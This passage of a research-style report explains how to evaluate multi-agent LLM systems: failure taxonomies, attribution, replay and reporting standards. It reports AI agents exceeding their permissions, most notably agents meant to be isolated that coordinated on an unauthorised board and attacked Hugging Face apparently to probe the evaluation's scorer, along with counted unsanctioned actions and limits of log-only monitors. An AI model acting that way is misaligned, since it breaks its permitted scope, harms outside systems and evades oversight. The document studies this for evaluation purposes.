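These percentages add up to 100 across the three groups, although one run can contain several failures, so the 15.7% for repeated steps isn't the share of runs in which agents repeated steps. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports the same percentages as rates in the logs of its own agents. Two separate collections would rarely match on every type, so readers shouldn't count the agreement as a second measurement.

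The MAST work is also the source of a widely quoted range of failure rates, from 41% to 87%. These rates come from open-source systems that the researchers ran on benchmark tasks, not from systems in production. The benchmarks differed between systems, so readers can't use the rates to rank the systems.

### Failures that a general list misses

A list of failure types reflects the systems whose logs its developers read. MAST is based on systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep private state and may act for different people or organisations. It finds that three MAST failure types depend on a shared process and don't arise in such teams: repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation. These teams can also fail in ways that MAST doesn't cover, such as never discovering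 that one of the agents has the ability they need.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared three problem cases from their forecasting experiment against the failure categories in MAST. Two fitted reasonably well. In one, criticism from other agents made a correct minority view disappear. In the other, later stages of the pipeline didn't check whether the earlier evidence had any substance. The third case, in which agents seeking consensus settled near the midpoint of their forecasts, had no clear counterpart in MAST.

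Some failures are format errors that have little to do with reasoning or teamwork. AgentVerse, for example, starts by having a model recruit the team, and the model must propose a fixed number of agents in a fixed format. *MASLab* (2025), which brings many multi-agent methods together in one codebase, reports how often this system failed because of format errors when it ran on Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. They made up 57% of its failures on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 53% of those on MMLU-Pro. The system never produced a final answer in the runs with these errors.

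The researchers chose this combination because its score was an outlier, so the share is probably much lower in most systems. But the case shows that a system can score low on mathematics because its replies are badly formatted, even when its mathematics is correct. An annotator using MAST might label both formatting failures and misunderstandings of the problem as disobeying the task specification. The two need different fixes, since a developer can often make the software accept badly formatted replies.

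### Types derived from a system's own logs

In response to such gaps, some of the researchers behind MAST now propose deriving a separate list for each system. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, present a method called AdaMAST, which works in four stages:

1. A language model reads the system's logs and extracts the subject area, the agents' roles and recurring behaviour.
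2. It proposes types of failure for the system as a whole, for particular roles and for the subject area.
3. It removes duplicates and any type that the logs don't support.
4. Four language models independently apply the list to logs that played no part in creating it. If their average κ is below 0.75 or the list covers too few of the failures, the method revises the list and tries again.

The argument for separate lists is that some failures occur only in one kind of system. For example, a programming agent can choose a greedy strategy, which takes the best-looking option at each step, for a problem that needs dynamic programming. A general list would not need to include this mistake. The number of role-specific failure types also depends on the architecture. AdaMAST found 13 for one team with several roles and none for a simple solver-verifier pair.

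Lists of failure types for six subject areas had little in common. The average Jaccard overlap between two lists, which is the number of types they share divided by the number of distinct types across both, was 0.14. Two lists of 14 types with that overlap would share three or four. Some of the difference may come from the method, because a language model that reads the same logs twice might also divide or name the failures differently.

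A comparison with human labels gives better evidence that the lists are useful. On TRAIL, a set of expert-annotated logs, AdaMAST's types matched the experts' labels with a κ of 0.682, compared with 0.516 for the benchmark's own hand-written types. Cemri and colleagues consider this comparison a necessary addition to the fourth stage, which tests whether models apply the types consistently but not whether the types are correct.

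AdaMAST's practical advantage over MAST can be small. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a programming agent solved only one more task when it used AdaMAST (70%) than when it used MAST (68%). It solved 60% when it reflected on its mistakes in free text.

Separate lists also make teams harder to compare. If a firm derives one list for its heat pump team and another for a competing team, a difference in the counts may come only from differences between the lists. The firm could use a common list to compare the teams and a list specific to each team to decide what to repair.

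### Why successful runs need logs too

A type of error can be common in failed runs without contributing to the failures. If a team of agents repeats steps in 60% of its failed runs and 60% of its successful runs, repetition doesn't distinguish the two. An agent may repeat a search because a page didn't load, for example, and still finish the task correctly. An evaluator who keeps only the failed runs can't tell whether repetition is harmless or a likely cause of failure.

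Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared failed and successful runs. They ran 7,300 debates with open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on eight datasets, covering medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. Of these debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong result, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. The researchers had language models label the errors in these 3,211 debates. They also had a sample of 500 successful debates labelled, from the six datasets that don't involve programming.

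Even among the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. The table compares them with failed debates from the same six datasets.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus or decision | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery or correction | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus (a kind of consensus error) | 20% | 71% |
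| Persistent wrong framing (a kind of recovery error) | 8% | 60% |

Pitre and colleagues found that successful and unsuccessful teams made reasoning errors equally often, but successful teams were far more likely to correct them. They conclude that teams fail less because they make mistakes than because they don't recover from them.

Part of this difference is built into the comparison. A team of agents that ends with a wrong answer after several rounds has by definition left an error uncorrected. The labelling also differed, because the model's instructions for failed debates presupposed a failure and asked for an explanation, while for successful debates it looked for errors without knowing the result. Communication errors were more common in the successful debates (34.6% against 18.4%), which the researchers attribute to the different instructions. They therefore interpret only the large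 gaps.

The labels agree reasonably well with human judgment. Three annotators described what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates before they saw the list of error types, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of the list's detailed types. The study covers only debates about answers, not teams that write software together or work through shared files, as the heat pump team does.

The debate logs also show how often a correct minority persuades the majority, which is some of the evidence that theories of debate need. A minority that started out correct changed the final result in 5.8% of debates and failed to in 13.5%. A majority that started out correct ended up with a wrong result in 3.6% of debates and kept the correct one in 35.0%.

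These figures vary with the task. On medical questions, where agents could consult textbooks, groups with a wrong majority recovered in 56% of debates and stayed wrong in 37%. On ethical questions, where fewer facts could settle the debate, they recovered in 3% and stayed wrong in 26%.

### Shares of failures and shares of runs

Counting error types only among failures can also make an improvement look like a problem. Pitre and colleagues compared debates on the same questions with and without retrieval, which gives the agents relevant documents. Retrieval cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Consensus errors made up a larger share of the failures with retrieval than without it, although retrieval reduced their total number.

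Retrieval can make failures after premature consensus less common overall while increasing their share of all failures. Suppose that 75 of 100 debates fail without retrieval, 60 of them after premature consensus. With retrieval, 36 of 100 fail, 32 of them after premature consensus. These cases rise from 80% to 89% of failures but fall from 60% to 32% of all debates. Evaluators can't calculate the share of all debates from failed runs alone, so they also need the total number of runs.

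In the same study, increasing the team from three to seven agents didn't significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but the larger teams more often suppressed a correct minority answer or failed to recover after an agent had said it didn't know. Because these comparisons changed one feature at a time on the same questions, they are better evidence about causes than the counts in the logs.

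### Naming the agent responsible

To repair a team of agents, a developer needs to know where a failure started. *Failure attribution* means naming the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a log from the MAST collection that shows why this is difficult. A team was building a file-transfer program, and the reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead wrote tests for a function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them as correct. Readers of the log might disagree about whether to blame the tester, who made the first mistake, or the second review, which should have caught it.

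Researchers often test attribution methods on Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Cemri and colleagues note that even strong language models struggle to find the agent or the step in raw logs.

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has a team's own agents diagnose faults in their run. Each agent reviews its own part in the run and the evidence about the others, then votes privately on which components were at fault. These can include software, equipment and people as well as agents. The method does not try to identify the step at which the fault occurred.

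The votes don't all count equally. If a system has *N* components, an agent's vote has the weight

*w* = 0.25 + ½(1 − *d*/*N*),

where *d* is the number of components on which its vote differs from a vote against itself alone. With seven components, an agent that blames only itself gets a weight of 0.75. An agent that blames one other component differs in two places and gets 0.61. Two agents that blame the reviewer therefore outweigh a writer that blames itself, but one doesn't.

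Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compared this vote with a single language model that read the whole log. They used three models and three sets of cases: a simulated rehabilitation clinic, a team of twelve trading agents and 121 logs from Who&When. They had planted the faults in the clinic and the trading team themselves. For example, the trading team's news analyst invented a corporate scandal. The vote did better than the single model in all nine combinations of model and case set. The difference was significant in eight of them and was as large as 50 percentage points.

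The advantage came from independent judgment. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to converge on the same component, often the wrong one. Letting them question one another didn't make up for the loss and used far more resources. The three reviewers who all relied on one summary also lacked independent judgment.

The comparison may favour the vote when several components fail at once. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used the true number of faulty components to decide how many of the vote's highest-scoring components to name, but they scored the single evaluator's answer as given. An investigator of a real failure wouldn't know that number. This matters mainly for the clinic, because the Who&When and trading cases each had exactly one faulty component.

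### Using the team's topology to classify failures

Liu and colleagues' method assigns MAST failure types to a log without identifying the agent or step responsible, which is an easier task than attribution. It first infers the topology from the messages. It then gives a language model the log, the topology, a description of typical failures under that topology, and how often each type occurred under it in earlier logs.

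The measure of success was the macro-F1 score. For each type, F1 combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found), and equals 1 only if both are perfect. The macro score averages F1 over all 14 types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

| Information given to the model (851 logs) | Small model (gpt-mini) | Larger model (gpt-5.4) |
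|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.173 | 0.372 |
| Log and information about the true topology | 0.350 | 0.399 |

The small model scored 0.346 with the topology the method inferred, almost as high as with the true topology. The extra information doubled the small model's score but helped the larger model only a little. Some of the gain may come from the earlier failure rates, because a model that knows which failure types are common under a topology can match more labels without reading the log any better.

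All these scores are low, and even the larger model with full information was far from reproducing the labels in the MAST collection. Errors in the labels may partly explain this, because a language model, not an expert, assigns them when MAST is applied at scale. An evaluator who reports automatic failure counts should therefore check a sample by hand.

Liu and colleagues also found that different topologies are associated with different failures (*p* < 10⁻⁶⁹). In layered teams, for instance, agents more often ignored or withheld information. That *p*-value was calculated as if each failure label were a separate observation, although one log can contribute several. In the MAST logs, topology also varies with the framework, so either could explain the pattern. A further 408 logs address this problem because they come from all four topologies run in the same software, and the researchers report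 a qualitatively similar pattern there.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

A log shows what happened after a step, but not what would have happened without it. Pitre and colleagues found that after premature consensus, teams ignored a tool result in 11.6% of debates, 2.79 times the rate in comparable debates without premature consensus. Agreeing early may have led the agents to disregard evidence, but a confusing question could also have caused both the early agreement and the ignored result. The researchers say that such sequences don't establish causes.

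An evaluator can get stronger evidence by restoring the run to the point just before a suspicious step, changing only that step and letting the run continue. In the notation used earlier for an agent's history *h*ₜ and action αₜ, the effect of replacing the action with another action α′ₜ is

Δₜ = *P*(success | *h*ₜ, α′ₜ) − *P*(success | *h*ₜ, αₜ).

To estimate how a step affects the chance of success, an evaluator needs several replays with the step replaced and several with the original step, because the later steps vary by chance. Suppose the evaluator replaces an agent's irrelevant tests with suitable ones and continues the run 20 times, and 14 of these continuations succeed. With the irrelevant tests, four out of 20 succeed. The estimated effect is 50 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14 points. A single successful replay would have been weak evidence that the replacement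 helped, since a fifth of the replays with the original tests also succeeded.

The evaluator could then keep the irrelevant tests and replace the reviewer's approval with a rejection. If most runs then succeed too, both steps contributed to the failure, and it can't be attributed to one agent alone.

Replay has its own difficulties:

- Replacing the last step with the correct answer rescues almost any run. The evaluator needs a rule for choosing replacements, for example that they may use only information the agent had at the time, and may look for the earliest step whose correction helps.
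- Two mistakes can each be enough to make a run fail. Correcting either one alone then changes nothing, and each looks harmless until the evaluator corrects both.
- The evaluator must restore files, memory and other state as well as messages. If the first run's order for a dataset arrives during the replay, as in the example of Casheekar and Tangirala, the two versions differ in more than one step.

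Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used a limited form of replay to study their own method. For the Who&When and trading cases, they went back to stored sessions and repeated only the vote, changing the information the agents saw. The sessions and the agents' own assessments stayed the same, so the result is much stronger evidence that sharing the assessments reduced accuracy than a comparison of separate sessions would have been. Liu and colleagues mention another use of replay, in which AgenTracer's developers labelled logs by replaying runs and planting faults, then trained a model on those logs to attribute failures.

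No method that uses only the log can answer a question that depends on facts outside it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that if two possible runs leave identical records but the system kept to its goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so one verdict will be wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. In their example, a reference in a bibliography looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, and only a search of the literature can show whether it does. If the heat pump report cites a sales figure and the log contains only the writer's note, the evaluator has to open the original page to check the figure.

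### The Hugging Face incident

Incidents can show that an evaluator has chosen the wrong unit to evaluate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

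If the agents had stayed isolated, an evaluator could have scored each one as a separate case and calculated how often an agent of this kind attacks an outside system. Once the agents could exchange messages, their choices were no longer independent, and they acted as a connected population. The 58% participation rate (700 of 1,200) describes this one event. It isn't the probability that a single agent would attack if it ran alone, or that another population of 1,200 would do the same.

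The agents also used a different topology from the one in the evaluation plan. A report based only on the plan would have described 1,200 agents with no links between them. Evaluators therefore need to record the links they intended and check the logs to see which agents reached which others.

That check requires nearly complete records. Suppose an evaluator keeps the logs of a random tenth of the agents. For any two agents that exchanged messages, the chance of having both logs is only about 1%. The remaining logs might show that an agent received instructions, but usually not what led the sender to write them. The evaluator would also have to estimate the number of participants instead of counting them.

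Records of what agents wrote also help explain why they acted. METR judged that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A list of the systems the agent reached would have left both explanations open. METR's judgment is still an interpretation, because the agent may not have written down everything that affected its choice.

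### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. An evaluator could report this as about 8% of runs with at least one unsanctioned action, or as about 16 unsanctioned actions per 100 runs.

| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one unsanctioned action | 10 / 122 | 8.2% |
| Unsanctioned actions per 100 runs | 100 × 19 / 122 | 15.6 |
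| Unsanctioned actions per affected run | 19 / 10 | 1.9 |

A firm can use the first figure to estimate how likely a run is to need an investigation. The second is more useful for estimating total damage if each action causes about the same harm. A reader could easily take "19 in 122" to mean that almost 16% of runs went wrong, nearly twice the actual share.

The choice of unit can also change which system looks safer. Suppose a second system took 15 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, each in a different run. It would have fewer unsanctioned actions than the first system but more affected runs. An evaluator who chose the unit after counting could present either system as safer, so evaluators should choose it beforehand.

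If the 122 runs were independent, the 95% interval for the share of affected runs would be about 4.5% to 14.4%. An evaluator shouldn't calculate the interval from the 19 actions, because actions in the same run aren't independent.

### The limits of incident evidence

An incident proves that a behaviour can happen under at least one set of conditions, which can be enough to disprove a claim that a safeguard makes the behaviour impossible. The Hugging Face incident, for example, disproved the assumption that the agents in that evaluation were isolated.

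An incident record is much weaker evidence of how often the behaviour happens. People investigate an incident because it was serious and someone noticed it. They rarely count similar runs in which nothing happened or the behaviour went unnoticed. If one lab reports more incidents than another, its agents may behave worse, or it may run more of them and keep better logs. The Institute's count avoids part of this problem because it includes the 112 runs without an unsanctioned action, but the 8.2% rate applies only to the models, tasks and permissions in the runs it counted.

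A single incident can't show which condition was responsible. The Hugging Face incident combined a particular model, a particular task, a large population and a message board. The record can't show whether 20 agents would also have attacked, or whether 1,200 would have attacked without the board. To find out, an evaluator would have to run the agents in a closed copy of the environment, with and without a way to exchange messages, and repeat each condition with several whole populations.

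## What papers disclose and what a report should contain

An evaluator needs to know the original conditions to repeat an incident in a closed environment or compare two published results, but papers often leave some of them out. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that named the same model but gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi had found that the harnesses differed, but they still didn't know which score to cite.

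### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked how much twelve well-known benchmark papers and their public code repositories disclose about the tests. Eight papers introduced agent benchmarks, such as WebArena and GAIA, and four introduced classical benchmarks with fixed questions, such as MMLU. They scored each paper in five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. A paper's overall score is the average of the fields that apply to it.

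| Field | What a reader should find | Agent benchmarks | Classical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, tasks used, scoring program | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact environment | 0.44 | Doesn't apply |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling settings, attempts per task, run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
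| Failures | Number of failures of each type, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the agents, and none fully specified the harness. Seven received half marks for the harness because they described the software and tools but didn't identify the exact environment. Developers usually distribute a test environment as a container image, a package of programs and files. A paper can identify the image by its tag or its digest. A tag is a name the developer can later move to a different image, while a digest is a code calculated from the image's contents. None of the eight papers gave a digest, so someone who follows the same instructions a year later may run the tests in a changed environment without noticing.

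By Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own scores, the harness field, which applies only to agents, raises the agent papers' average rather than lowering it as they suggest. The agent papers scored 0.44 on that field, and without it their average would fall from 0.38 to 0.36. Among the four fields that apply to both groups, the scores differ most on cost, followed by benchmark identity.

The audit is a pilot. One person scored each paper once, and the researchers expect that a second auditor could change two or three scores. For two of the agent benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor worked only from the abstracts and repositories because the online versions of the papers failed to load. Some scores look inconsistent. The paper on MBPP, a programming benchmark, got full marks for cost because it reports the computing used for training, but the SWE-bench paper also reports this and got zero. If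 MBPP had received zero for cost, the average for the classical benchmark papers would be 0.59, still well above the agent papers' 0.38.

These averages describe twelve papers that introduced benchmarks, not the many later papers that report results on them. The SWE-bench paper, for example, scored zero for its harness partly because it tested models without an agent harness. The audit also doesn't specifically cover multi-agent papers. None of its five fields covers which agents could communicate with each other, what each one knew or how the group decided, so a paper could get full marks without reporting any of this. A low score doesn't mean that the experiment was bad. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements.

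There is some evidence that poor disclosure hinders later work. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and published their materials. Only five of these provided enough to run the experiment again, and none of the five had its results fully reproduced.

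### What existing guidance asks for

Xuan and colleagues ask evaluators to describe the starting states, permitted actions, randomness, stopping rules, what the system can observe, how its partners behave, and what persists or resets between runs. For multi-agent benchmarks, they also ask for the agents' roles, differences in what they know, memory, turn-taking, and any hidden goals or constraints.

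Hidden goals and unequal information can change what a result means. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent settle on €9,000 for a heat pump. To judge whether the buyer's agent negotiated well, a reader needs to know that the seller's agent had instructions to accept anything above €7,000, and whether the buyer's agent knew this. The multi-agent list has no separate entry for the decision rule, perhaps because Xuan and colleagues were thinking of negotiation and social interaction, where agents often don't vote.

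The guidelines of Baltes and colleagues give more detail on how to report each item and distinguish requirements from recommendations. They require researchers to describe each agent's role and how the agents communicate, and to summarise the tools available to the model. They recommend describing how an agent delegates work and gets it back. They also recommend publishing the exact tool descriptions, because the wording and order of those descriptions influence which tool a model chooses.

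They recommend publishing two kinds of record. An *interaction log* contains the prompts and responses, which a person can observe from outside. A *runtime trace* records what happens in between, including tool calls, subagent calls and their results. For the heat pump team, the interaction log might contain only the client's brief and the finished report, while the runtime trace would include the writer's searches. Baltes and colleagues note that frameworks differ in whether and how they log messages between agents, so the firm would have to check that its records include the reviewer's comments.

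A runtime trace also shows which parts of the configuration the agents used. For example, the firm may have given the writer a file of instructions on citing sources, but only the trace can show whether the software loaded it in a particular run.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, Gradient Institute, Australia, 2025) is written for organisations that control all of their own agents. It recommends four stages of testing: simplified simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a limited pilot, and full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage don't fit those of the previous stage, the organisation should find out why before continuing. Even a successful pilot can mislead, because people usually supervise it more closely than they will the finished system and may correct coordination problems that would otherwise show.

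Reid and colleagues want a simulation to include the environment, all the agents, the systems that carry their messages, and the controls that limit what the agents can do. The agents should have the same configuration they will have when deployed, including the exact wording of their prompts.

They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. With a factor of 3, a failure rate of 2% becomes 6%. Choosing the factor is a matter of judgment, and multiplying doesn't help if the simulation produced no failures, since the result is still zero. After 60 independent runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, so it would be safer to apply the factor to that upper limit.

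*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent attempted, what it technically completed, what complied with the rules, and what someone verified from outside. For instance, the writer agent may complete an order for a sales dataset without having permission to spend money. A report that counts only completed orders would list this as a success.

### A table of conditions to report

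The table combines this guidance with the evidence from earlier sections. Its last column lists the sources that recommend reporting each item. "Inferred" marks details that follow from the experiments and incidents described earlier.

| Condition | What to state | What goes wrong if it is missing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and versions | Exact version and settings for each agent, and the dates of the runs | Readers may treat results from two different models as results from one | Baltes and colleagues |
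| Roles and prompts | Each agent's full instructions, including hidden goals | Readers can't tell an effect of the team from an effect of the wording | Baltes and colleagues; Xuan and colleagues |
| Topology and turn order | Who can write to whom and when, and which links the agents used | Copied judgments look like independent agreement | Baltes and colleagues; Xuan and colleagues; links used: inferred |
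| Shared and private information | What each agent can see at each stage | A gain from more information looks like a gain from teamwork | Xuan and colleagues; separate entry for each stage: inferred |
| Memory | What each agent keeps between turns and runs, and how the software shortens long histories | Readers blame an agent for ignoring text that the software had removed | Xuan and colleagues; Baltes and colleagues |
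| Decision rule | How separate outputs become one, including ties and missing replies | A fallback answer looks like the group's decision | Baltes and colleagues; ties and missing replies: inferred |
| Stopping rule | What ends a run, and how many runs reached a limit | An effect of longer discussion looks like an effect of the decision rule | Xuan and colleagues; Moghadasi and Ghaderi; runs at the limit: inferred |
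| Tools and permissions | Each agent's tools, and what it may read or change | Readers credit the model with something a tool did | Baltes and colleagues; Xuan and colleagues |
| Budget | Limits and actual use of tokens, tool calls, time and money | A gain from more compute looks like a gain from teamwork | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; limits beside actual use: inferred |
| Partners | Models, instructions and behaviour of outside agents, simulated users and judges | Success with one partner looks like a general ability | Xuan and colleagues |
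| Environment and reset | Exact version, starting state, what the evaluator restored, and unfinished operations | One run changes the next | Xuan and colleagues; Moghadasi and Ghaderi; unfinished operations: Casheekar and Tangirala |
| Number of runs | Separate runs, tasks, agents per run, and the unit used for intervals | A few runs with many agents look like strong evidence | Repeated runs: Reid and colleagues; unit: inferred |
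| Logs | Messages, tool calls, votes and final state, and anything removed | Nobody can check what the agents did | Baltes and colleagues; votes: inferred |

A report can cover many of these conditions in little space. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) lists the framework, prompts, tools, token limits, memory and number of repetitions in a nine-row table. The table shows that each topology had its own addition to the prompt, so comparing topologies also meant comparing slightly different prompts. This might be unavoidable if agents need instructions on where to send their messages.

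Even the number of agents can be ambiguous. When calculating costs, *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) counts only roles that call a language model. Three specialists and a model that summarises their work count as four roles, but software that only joined their answers wouldn't count as a role. In one of the paper's designs, the system chooses from a pool of five roles and may use one twice or skip another, so a list of the roles doesn't show which ones were used in a particular run.

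Software can record much of this information automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines each for two open-source agents, which save the settings and costs at the end of every run. Their program for checking these files finds missing entries and wrong data types, but it would accept a temperature of 999. (Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output and is usually between 0 and 2.)

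Härer (2025), in *Specification and Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, puts the agents' prompts, permitted actions and scoring rules into files that the software uses to run the agents. The description is therefore less likely to differ from the system. Härer tested the prototype on only 18 small cybersecurity tasks per model, so the results show that the approach can work but not whether it suits large systems.

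### Standards fixed too early

A fixed list can become outdated, and researchers may start designing systems to fit it. Xuan and colleagues warn against settling on a small set of protocols and environments too soon. They propose standardising how evaluators state and report claims while keeping environments, partners and measurements varied.

Every report that uses the table above should therefore state its stopping rule, but teams don't all have to stop after three rounds. Evaluators should also be able to answer "unknown" or "doesn't apply" and to add conditions. Additions matter because a list that works for one agent, such as Moghadasi and Ghaderi's five fields, leaves out most of what distinguishes one team from another.

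### Confidential prompts, private data and changing models

If a firm does not want to publish its prompts, Baltes and colleagues accept summaries and representative examples, and ask authors to mark any passages they have changed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also accept a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Two reports with the same hash almost certainly used the same prompt, but readers cannot learn what the prompt says from the hash.

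Leaving out a prompt can also hide other conditions. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each prompt contains the agent's role, its position in the topology and the rules for ending its work. A firm that keeps such prompts secret should describe the topology and stopping rule separately.

Baltes and colleagues consider the evaluation of a closed system a valid contribution, though a weaker one the less of the system readers can inspect. But they say researchers must fully disclose the instruments they use to measure the system. The firm could therefore keep its reviewers' prompts confidential, but if it uses a language model to score the reviewers' work, it should publish that model's prompt.

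Logs may contain personal data or business secrets. Baltes and colleagues say that authors must anonymise personal identifiers and replace proprietary code with placeholders. If each name is replaced with the same label throughout, readers can still follow who did what. If a firm can't publish the messages, it could publish the sender, recipient, time and length of each one. Readers could then check the topology and the number of rounds, although they couldn't judge the agents' reasons.

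A provider can change a model behind its API without changing the model's name. Baltes and colleagues therefore require the exact version and the date of the study, and recommend saving the fingerprint, a code some providers supply to identify the configuration that produced a reply. Researchers can tell from a changed fingerprint that the configuration is different, but they can't use it to restore the old one. Baltes and colleagues also recommend including an open model as a baseline, because other researchers can download and keep the same version.

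*What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports a separate random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, for each of three agents and a temperature of zero for the judge. These details are useful, but they don't guarantee that a repeated run will give the same results. Baltes and colleagues point out that even at zero temperature, a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

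A change in the model can also spoil a comparison within one study. If the firm tests its team in June and the single agent in September, the model may have changed in between. Alternating between the two over the same few days would prevent such a change from favouring either one.

### The table filled in for a review panel

Suppose the firm with the heat pump team sets up a panel of three agents to check drafts before clients see them. To test the panel, the firm takes 50 drafts with 40 claims each, plants four errors in every draft, and has the panel flag the wrong claims. This example and its results are invented.

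| Condition | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Models and versions | The same model for all three reviewers, with its dated version; temperature 1; runs on 7–9 September 2026 |
| Roles and prompts | One reviewer checks figures, one checks sources, one checks reasoning; full prompts in an appendix; no hidden goals |
| Topology and turn order | In round 1, all three judge the draft separately. The software then sends each reviewer the others' flags and reasons, and all three judge again |
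| Shared and private information | All see the draft and the client's brief. Only the source checker sees the cited pages. From round 2, all see everyone's flags and reasons |
| Memory | Reviewers keep their own notes from round 1 to round 2 and nothing from one run to the next |
| Decision rule | A claim goes back to the writer if at least two reviewers flag it in round 2. After an unreadable reply, the software asks once more and then uses the reviewer's round 1 vote, which happened in 6 runs |
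| Stopping rule | After two rounds or ten minutes; no run reached the time limit |
| Tools and permissions | The source checker can open saved copies of the cited pages; nobody can edit the draft or use the internet |
| Budget | At most 20,000 tokens per reviewer and round, or 120,000 in total; average use 84,000 tokens and nine page requests |
| Partners | One writer agent produced all the drafts; its model and prompt are in the appendix; it doesn't reply to the reviewers |
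| Environment and reset | Container image with digest; a new folder for every run; read-only pages, so no operation can remain unfinished |
| Number of runs | 50 drafts, each reviewed five times, for 250 runs; intervals calculated across drafts |
| Logs | All prompts, messages, page requests and votes from both rounds, with codes in place of client names |

Some of these entries limit what the firm can claim. Since the writer never replies, the test can't show how the reviewers behave when someone argues with them. The source checker can share its findings only through its flags and reasons, so the other two reviewers may judge a source they have never seen. Because all the drafts come from one writer, the panel may be good at spotting that writer's phrasing.

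The votes from both rounds are especially useful. If the firm saved only the final list of flagged claims, nobody could tell later whether the discussion had changed the outcome.

### Choosing comparisons

The filled-in table describes the panel but doesn't show which conditions affect its results. Testing every combination of two settings for each of ten conditions would require 1,024 versions of the panel, or 256,000 runs at 250 runs per version. The firm therefore has to choose a few comparisons relevant to what it wants to claim.

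The firm can apply other decision rules, such as one flag or unanimity, to the saved votes with little extra work. It can also work out what would happen if the panel stopped after round 1 whenever the reviewers agreed. A rule that allows a third round would need new runs, as would any rule that might change how the reviewers vote. For example, if their prompts include the rule that the majority decides, a reviewer might flag doubtful claims more freely than it would if its own vote were enough.

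The votes from round 1 also give a first comparison without interaction, because the reviewers hadn't yet seen one another's judgments. To separate the effect of the discussion from that of a second look at the draft, the firm needs a control like Bertalanič and Fortuna's, in which each reviewer rereads only its own notes before voting again, with the same number of calls. Suppose the panel catches 76% of the planted errors in round 1 and 84% in round 2, while the reviewers who reread their own notes reach 83%. Then the second look explains most of the improvement, and the discussion adds about one percentage point. The firm must also compare how many sound claims each version wrongly flags.

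To claim that a panel works better than one reviewer, the firm needs a single-agent baseline, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also recommends. The single agent should get all three sets of instructions, the client's brief, the saved pages, a limit of 120,000 tokens and the chance to review the draft twice. The firm should report how many tokens the agent used.

Reid and colleagues suggest three other baselines: human teams, known best solutions, and the system's own earlier results. The earlier results can help show whether the panel gets worse over time, but not whether it needs three agents.

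If the panel will also check drafts from other writers, the firm could test it on 50 more drafts, with the same kinds of planted errors, from a writer that runs on a different model. If the panel does worse on these drafts, its first result depended partly on the original writer. To find out whether the panel keeps its advantage over the single agent, the firm would also have to test the single agent on the new drafts.

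The number of repeated runs also depends on the claim. If the firm can pay for only 50 runs, it should have the panel review all 50 drafts once to measure average performance, or fewer drafts several times each to measure consistency.

The original test takes 250 runs. The rereading control, the single agent and the second set of drafts each add 250, for a total of 1,000. Testing the single agent on the second set as well brings the total to 1,250. This is far fewer than 256,000 but may still be too expensive for a small research group.

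Not every claim needs all of these runs. If a client only wants to know how many errors the panel finds, the first 250 are enough. Xuan and colleagues also reply to the objection about cost by pointing out that many evaluators already collect the evidence they need and then discard it. Saving the panel's votes allows several comparisons without more runs.

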